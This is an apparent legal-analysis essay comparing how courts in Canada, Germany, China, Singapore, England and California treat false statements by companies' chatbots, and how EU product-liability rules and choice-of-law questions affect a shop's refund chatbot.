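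Faster rulings often rest on less evidence. The Hamburg court ruled on Grok's claim about Campact within two months of the post, but without any evidence from xAI. Faster rulings can also be short-lived. A developer that redesigned its shopping agent in March 2026 to fit the temporary ban on Perplexity's assistant would have wasted its work, because an appeal court lifted the ban in August.

Even a first judgment after a full trial may not last. In the printer case, the appeal court rejected the trial judge's rule on constructive knowledge nine months later.

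General principles can also outlive the technology in the original case. Singapore's judges developed their test for mistaken prices in a dispute about a website in 2003, and the Singapore Court of Appeal applied it to trading algorithms in 2020. The tribunal in *Moffatt* knew nothing about how the chatbot worked, so its main point, that a company is responsible for the information its website gives customers, applies equally to a language model released last month. But such principles contain little technical detail, so they do not show an engineer how to test a chatbot.

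A Hangzhou Internet Court judge surnamed Xiao also defends caution in a comment printed with Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an's newspaper report on the invented campus (2026). Xiao shares the court's worry that strict liability would hold back innovation, and adds that basing liability on fault lets courts raise the standard as techniques improve. The court itself placed the provider's duties in a "dynamically adjustable framework" (CTILS's translation).

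This is a good argument against fixing technical requirements too early, since a court in 2023 might have ordered a chatbot operator to use a method that was obsolete by 2025. But a standard of fault can develop only if courts keep receiving cases, and the Hangzhou ruling requires users to prove both fault and a loss, which few people with small losses will try to do. Users also bear the losses from errors while courts wait. A chatbot that gives 1,000 wrong answers a year will give about 1,250 in the 15 months it took to decide *Moffatt*.

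### Regulators and consumer associations

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains when lawsuits are likely to fail to prevent harm. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to take care if the people it harms are unlikely to sue, or if it could not pay for the harm. Regulation works better in those situations. Lawsuits work better when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, because a company facing liability can choose the cheapest precaution itself.

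Chatbot errors about refunds cause small losses spread across many customers, so few sue. That is a reason to regulate, but the shop knows its refund policy and its customers' questions better than any official could. A sensible regulator would therefore require the shop to test its chatbot's answers about prices and refunds, but let the shop choose the software.

Regulators can act within days. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the authority listed the changes it wanted, including an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and set a deadline of 30 April for most of them. The service returned on 28 April, less than six weeks after the fault.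 The authority told OpenAI what to build, which none of the five courts in the first table did for the companies in their cases.

An inquiry can also have an effect before the regulator reaches a conclusion. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors the month after the US Federal Trade Commission began its inquiry into AI companions, although the company was also facing lawsuits.

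Lawsuits by public authorities are slower than such inquiries but can start before a private case ends. California sued OpenAI about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. A state can sue even if no single customer's loss would justify the cost, and it has no reason to settle for a coupon. The case will still have to go through the courts, with the same exchange of documents and expert evidence that took 18 months in *Quoine*.

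Consumer associations can look for errors themselves. Anyone can ask a clinic's chatbot whether the clinic's doctors are specialists, and three questions were enough for the case in Hamm. An association could put the same questions to the chatbots of 100 clinics in a week and send a letter to each clinic whose chatbot gave a false answer. It could then publish the questions and the error rate, so that clinics it had not tested could check their own chatbots without waiting for a judgment.

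Neither regulators nor associations pursue everything, as Robert Brown found in Utah. Both tend to prefer errors that are easy to prove. Records show whether a doctor holds a title, but it is much harder to show that a chatbot steadily nudges customers towards a more expensive plan. Speed also brings a risk. A small business that receives a warning letter may remove a lawful and useful answer because it cannot afford to argue, and no judge will ever examine whether the demand was justified.

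## Whether courts in different countries ask for the same behaviour

Courts and regulators act mostly within their own borders, but a web shop's chatbot answers anyone who opens the page. Suppose the clothes shop sells its 200-dollar coat online in six places, and the chatbot tells every customer that they can return sale items within 60 days. The customer buys the coat because of that answer and returns it unworn on day 40. The shop refuses a refund because its real policy excludes sale items. The usual cooling-off periods for online purchases have ended (14 days in Germany and England, seven in China), so the customer has only the chatbot's promise to rely on.

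### One promise in six legal systems

| Place | Likely result | Main legal ground | Decided or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Customer wins | Negligent misrepresentation | Decided for a similar promise in *Moffatt*, which binds no other court |
| Germany | Customer wins | The promise became part of the sale contract | Inferred. The Hamm ruling covers unfair competition, not contracts |
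| China | Customer probably wins | Contract | Inferred. The Hangzhou ruling concerned a general-purpose app |
| Singapore | Customer wins | Misrepresentation or contract | Inferred. *Quoine* covers only deterministic programs |
| England | Customer wins | Misrepresentation or contract | Inferred from statute and older cases |
| California | Customer probably wins | Contract, promissory estoppel or consumer law | Inferred. No court appears to have decided a similar case |

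England and Singapore have almost identical Misrepresentation Acts. Under both, a company whose false statement led someone into a contract must pay damages unless it proves it reasonably believed the statement. The shop could hardly prove this, because it knew its own refund policy. The customer can also ask the court to cancel the sale, which would mean returning the coat and getting the 200 dollars back.

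Under German law, an individually agreed term overrides a company's standard terms, so a promise made in the chat would override the shop's returns page if a court accepted that a chatbot can agree such a term. In China, Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law makes a business responsible for contracts it concludes through an automated system. The Hangzhou court thought nobody could reasonably take a general app's offer of money as its developer's commitment, but a customer has good reason to believe what a shop's own assistant says about refunds. The shop's best argument would be the court's remark that the developer had not programmed the app to offer compensation.

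California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act prohibits sellers from claiming that a sale gives customers rights it does not give. A seller owes no damages under the Act if it proves that the error was unintentional and happened despite reasonable procedures to prevent it, and that it offered a suitable correction. Of the rules in the table, this one comes closest to practical guidance for a designer, which is to test the chatbot, keep the records and correct mistakes quickly.

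The amount the customer can recover also differs. Under the formula in *Moffatt*, the customer recovers the coat's price minus its value. If the coat was worth the full 200 dollars, that is nothing, and only a contract claim would help. An English court could order a full refund whatever the coat was worth. But the shop avoids all of these claims in the same way, by having the chatbot state the real policy or by honouring what the chatbot promised.

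### *Moffatt* and Hangzhou with the facts exchanged

The Canadian claimant in *Moffatt* won and the Chinese claimant in the Hangzhou case about the invented campus lost, mainly because the facts of the two cases differed. If the courts had swapped cases, each case would have ended in much the same way.

The Chinese user would have lost in British Columbia too. Negligent misrepresentation requires a loss, and he had suffered none. The tribunal would also probably not have found it reasonable to rely on an app's offer to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. If Moffatt had sued in Hangzhou, the court would have been considering an airline's statement about its own fares, which led a passenger to buy tickets and lose C$650.88. His claim would not have faced the objections that the user had suffered no loss and that the app was general-purpose.

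Air Canada lost after giving the tribunal no information about its chatbot. In Hangzhou, an airline that stayed silent might still have defeated a claim based on the false information, because the user had to prove fault. A passenger there would do better to sue for breach of contract, which usually does not require proof of fault under Chinese law.

### Differences that affect a designer

Two legal rules conflict for a designer only if no single behaviour satisfies both. By that test, the rulings rarely conflict, although they differ a good deal in how much they require.

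The disagreement over fault is smaller than it looks, because it partly reflects the different remedies the claimants sought. The operators that lost in Hamburg, Munich and Hamm faced injunctions. LG München I restated the general German rule that a court can order whoever causes a disturbance to stop, even if they were not at fault. Moffatt and Walters sought money, and a German consumer who seeks money for an unfair commercial practice also has to show intention or negligence, under a rule in force since 2022.

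The more persistent difference is over who has to prove what. The courts in Hangzhou and Georgia expected the claimant to prove fault. The English statute makes the company prove its reasonable belief, and German contract law presumes fault until the company disproves it. A deployer that keeps its test records is prepared for either approach, while one that keeps none is relying on the customer to sue where the claimant has to prove fault.

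Courts also disagree about warnings, which helped the operators in Hangzhou and Georgia but would probably count for less in Munich and Hamm. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, but that notice doesn't excuse a false answer. A company can satisfy all of these courts by both showing a clear warning and checking its answers.

Courts disagree most sharply over whether a machine's promise can express the company's intention. Judges in Canada, Germany and China all started from the idea that an AI system is not a legal person. The Canadian and German judges concluded that the company was therefore responsible for the chatbot. The Hangzhou court concluded that the promise was nobody's, whereas the UNCITRAL Model Law would attribute it to the system's user. A chatbot that promises only what its company will honour creates no dispute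 under any of these views. The differences matter to the customer, who may go unpaid, and to a company that wants to spend no more on accuracy than the law requires.

### Claims that the courts are converging

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a post on an Oxford law blog, Vetrugno points to four German rulings under different laws and concludes, "What looks like coincidence is convergence." The table also includes the Berlin perfume case, which the post leaves out.

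| Court | Legal basis | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, September 2025 | Competition law on dominant companies | Google won | Liability accepted only in principle |
| Hamburg, September 2025 | Corporate personality right | xAI lost | Brief reasons, little opposition |
| Hamm, May 2026 | Unfair-competition law | Aesthetify lost | Appeal allowed |
| Munich, May 2026 | Corporate personality right | Google lost | Interim injunction |
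| Berlin, June 2026 | Trade mark and unfair-competition law | Google won | Interim case |

All five are first-instance decisions, including the one from Hamm, where the case went straight to the higher regional court. Operators lost three of them. The perfume company had also relied on unfair-competition law, the same field as in Hamm, and LG Berlin II rejected its whole application. That doesn't directly contradict Hamm, because Aesthetify's chatbot was describing the company's own doctors, but it makes the pattern less consistent than if four rulings had gone the same way.

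Vetrugno has good support for a narrower claim. None of the courts that ruled against an operator accepted the AI as an independent party that could be blamed, and *Moffatt* and California's AB 316 fit this pattern. The courts agree much less about what an operator should do to avoid being sued. The Munich judges considered a duty to check answers that would arise only after a complaint, while the Hamm judges thought Aesthetify should have acted before launch.

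The phrase "common law of chatbots" overstates the evidence. DLA Piper based it on *Moffatt* and the Hamm ruling, and conceded that neither came from a high-level court. Common law in the usual sense develops because lower courts have to follow higher ones, and neither ruling binds lower courts. The firm's prediction may still prove right, since judges in many countries already hold companies to statements made by their employees and on their websites.

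Courts in different countries can reach the same result while applying different standards. In the Swiss commentary *Liability for AI*, Eckert (2026) expects Swiss courts to reach much the same conclusion as the court in Hamm, but describes a Swiss company's task as choosing the tool carefully, organising its use properly and monitoring its output. Those are duties of care, and in Hamm taking care was no defence to the injunction.

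An EU directive gives a stronger reason to expect European courts to agree than a handful of German rulings does. German law on misleading practices implements this 2005 directive, which applies in all 27 member states, and the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what it means. In 2015 that court considered the case of a Hungarian cable company that had given a customer the wrong dates for a period he had paid for. It held that a single wrong answer to a single customer can be a misleading practice, even if the company acted unintentionally and the customer could have found the right answer himself. A person gave that answer, but if the court treated a chatbot's answer in the same way, the main point in Hamm would apply across the EU.

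### The losses that European product law covers

Legislators can unify the law faster than courts, but the EU's most important recent attempt does not cover the case of the coat. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even when they are not at fault. It counts software as a product, including cloud-based AI systems, and the software's developer as a manufacturer. The Hangzhou court took the opposite view when it classified generative AI as a service.

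Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the rules into national law. The rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the old law. Because major developers release models every few months, most new claims should soon fall under the new rules.

The directive compensates individuals for certain kinds of damage only:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
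| The shop refuses to refund the coat | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| A false AI summary damages a publisher's reputation | No |
| An AI agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes, unless they can recover the photos at no cost |
| An AI agent deletes a shop's stock records | No, because the data served a professional purpose |
| A companion chatbot causes medically certified psychological illness | Yes, if the software was defective |
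| A customer has an allergic reaction after a chatbot wrongly calls a cake nut-free | The injury is covered, but the false answer may not count as a defect |

The directive would therefore not have helped Moffatt, the Munich publisher or the consumer association in Hamm. It matters more for cases like *Garcia* and *Raine*, which reached American courts first.

The outcome of the allergy example is uncertain because the directive says that information is not a product. In 2021, the Court of Justice held under the old law that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The supplier of the bakery's chatbot would compare the chatbot's false answer to the newspaper's advice. The customer would argue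 that the software was defective because it invents ingredients. A court would have to draw a line much like the one between design and expression in *Garcia*.

Where the directive does apply, it settles two points on which courts have differed. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that AI makes mistakes would not by itself excuse a developer whose system injured someone. A manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm, so an AI developer can't avoid liability by arguing that nobody programmed the dangerous answer.

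It is less clear when a deployer counts as a manufacturer. Januschewsky's Austrian guide for small businesses, *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), treats a company as a manufacturer when it offers software commercially under its own name, but not when it only uses AI internally. A shop that puts its logo on a rented chatbot falls between these two cases.

The same law also won't have quite the same effect in every country. Member states generally may not make the rules stricter or milder, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that their plans differ. The directive normally protects a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Germany keeps this defence for most products, while Finland excludes it. If a new model failed in a way no researcher had known about, its developer might escape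 liability in Germany but not in Finland. Finland and Sweden also proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to get a court to presume a defect when the technology is too complex to explain.

Many countries were also late in implementing the directive. By about August 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished, twelve with drafts, seven that had taken early steps and five with no visible progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, but by 4 December Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky. A directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties, so an injured Austrian would have to rely mainly on the old law until parliament acted. Januschewsky sensibly advises software sellers to prepare as though the new rules already applied.

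### The directive that the Commission withdrew

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have covered claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the provider's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the European Commission announced it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

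Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the proposed AI Liability Directive would have produced fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her argument has some merit, because the proposal left the meaning of fault to national law and let countries adopt rules more favourable to claimants. But the withdrawal removed only the proposed common minimum and left those national differences in place.

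The proposal would have done little for the coat customer. Its power to demand evidence applied to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and a refund chatbot would not usually be one. The customer also has a screenshot and can easily explain why they bought the coat. The proposal would have helped someone who was wrongly rejected for a job or a loan by an AI system and could not see why.

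### Finding out which law applies to a conversation

The shop cannot choose one law for all its customers. In the EU, if it directs its sales to Germany, for instance by offering delivery there, German consumers generally keep the mandatory protection of German law even if the shop's terms specify Californian law. This depends on the customer's habitual residence, not their current location.

Software usually guesses a user's country from their internet address, which shows where they seem to be connecting from rather than where they live. A Berliner on holiday in San Francisco appears to be Californian, and a virtual private network can make anyone appear to be anywhere. If the guess is right 98% of the time and the shop has 50,000 chats a year, the chatbot would give another country's rules in 1,000 of them. A delivery address is better evidence, but customers often ask about refunds before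 they enter one. The chatbot can ask which country to deliver to, though the answer would be misleading if the customer is buying a gift for someone abroad. Before payment, the shop should therefore confirm the buyer's country of residence and show the rules that apply.

A general-purpose AI service has a harder problem, because the reader's location may not determine where the service can be sued or under which law. The publisher could sue in Munich because its business was based there. EU rules on which country's law governs non-contractual claims exclude harm to reputation, so LG München I applied a German statute that lets the injured party choose the law of the place where the harm occurs, and the publisher chose German law. To predict this, Google would have had to know where the company in its answer was based as well as who was reading. An answer about both a Munich publisher and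 a Minnesota solar contractor could fall under two different laws.

### An injunction that crosses borders

Google asked the Munich court (LG München I) to limit any injunction to Germany. The court refused because EU rules gave it jurisdiction over the cross-border dispute and require other member states to recognise its judgment. It dealt with this in one paragraph and did not discuss whether the overviews would also have been unlawful in other countries, such as France or Ireland.

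The order's practical reach is clearest inside the EU. If Google removed the accusations in Germany but still showed them to readers in Vienna, the publisher could ask for a fine. The reasoning rests on European rules, so it doesn't clearly extend to a reader in Chicago. However, in a 2019 case about Facebook posts, the Court of Justice held that EU law does not prevent national courts from ordering worldwide removal.

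American courts may refuse to enforce a foreign court's order. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada ordered Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Google went to a federal court in California, which blocked enforcement in the United States because the order conflicted with Section 230. A 2010 American law also prevents courts from recognising foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American free speech protections, unless the defendant would have lost under American law too.

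Even so, Google may find it simplest to block the accusations everywhere, because it can check for one publisher's name without knowing anything about the reader, and few people outside Germany would miss the false answer. But if a court bans a true statement, a worldwide block would also keep accurate information from readers in countries where it is lawful.

### One strict system, local versions or no feature

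A deployer can have its system behave everywhere as the strictest court requires. This is easy to test and doesn't require guessing where customers are, but it subjects all of them to delays and refusals that one country's law requires. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls companies' habit of applying European rules worldwide when separate versions would cost too much the "Brussels effect". The cost argument is weaker for chatbots than for manufactured goods, because a deployer can change a system prompt for one country in minutes.

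Testing and maintaining local versions still costs money. Let *N* be the number of chats a year, *h* the share that a strict rule would send to an employee, *c* the cost of each such check, *s* the share of chats to which the strict law applies, and *V* the yearly cost of maintaining local versions. Local versions are cheaper if

(1 − *s*) × *N* × *h* × *c* > *V*.

Suppose the strict rule sends 5% of chats to staff at 4 dollars each, the law requires it for only 10% of chats, and local versions cost 12,000 dollars a year. With local versions, a shop with 100,000 chats a year would avoid 18,000 dollars in checks, for a net saving of 6,000 dollars. A shop with 10,000 chats would avoid only 1,800 dollars in checks, so it should apply the strict rule to everyone. The formula makes local versions look better than they are because it leaves out fines when the software places a customer in the wrong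 country, and the errors that extra checks would prevent in countries that don't require them.

"Strictest" is also hard to define when rules conflict. For example, Aesthetify's word filter complies with the injunction but may withhold information that patients need. The strict version should therefore require evidence for a statement rather than ban the subject.

Withdrawing a feature does the least harm when users can meet the same need another way. Google could stop showing overviews for searches that combine a company's name with a word like "scam" and leave the ordinary links in place. Withdrawing from a whole country, as OpenAI did when it blocked ChatGPT in Italy, is much more drastic because people there also lose all the harmless uses. This may still be the cheapest choice for a small company that earns less in that country than local legal advice would cost.

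The clothes shop can handle its own refund policy and customers' legal rights differently. The chatbot should state the shop's policy accurately to everyone, while software can look up the legal rights, which differ by country, in a table that a lawyer has checked. A customer in Berlin who asked about the coat would then read, "You can cancel within 14 days of receiving it. We don't offer a longer return period for sale items." A customer in a country missing from the table would get the shop's own policy and an offer to ask an employee about any further rights.
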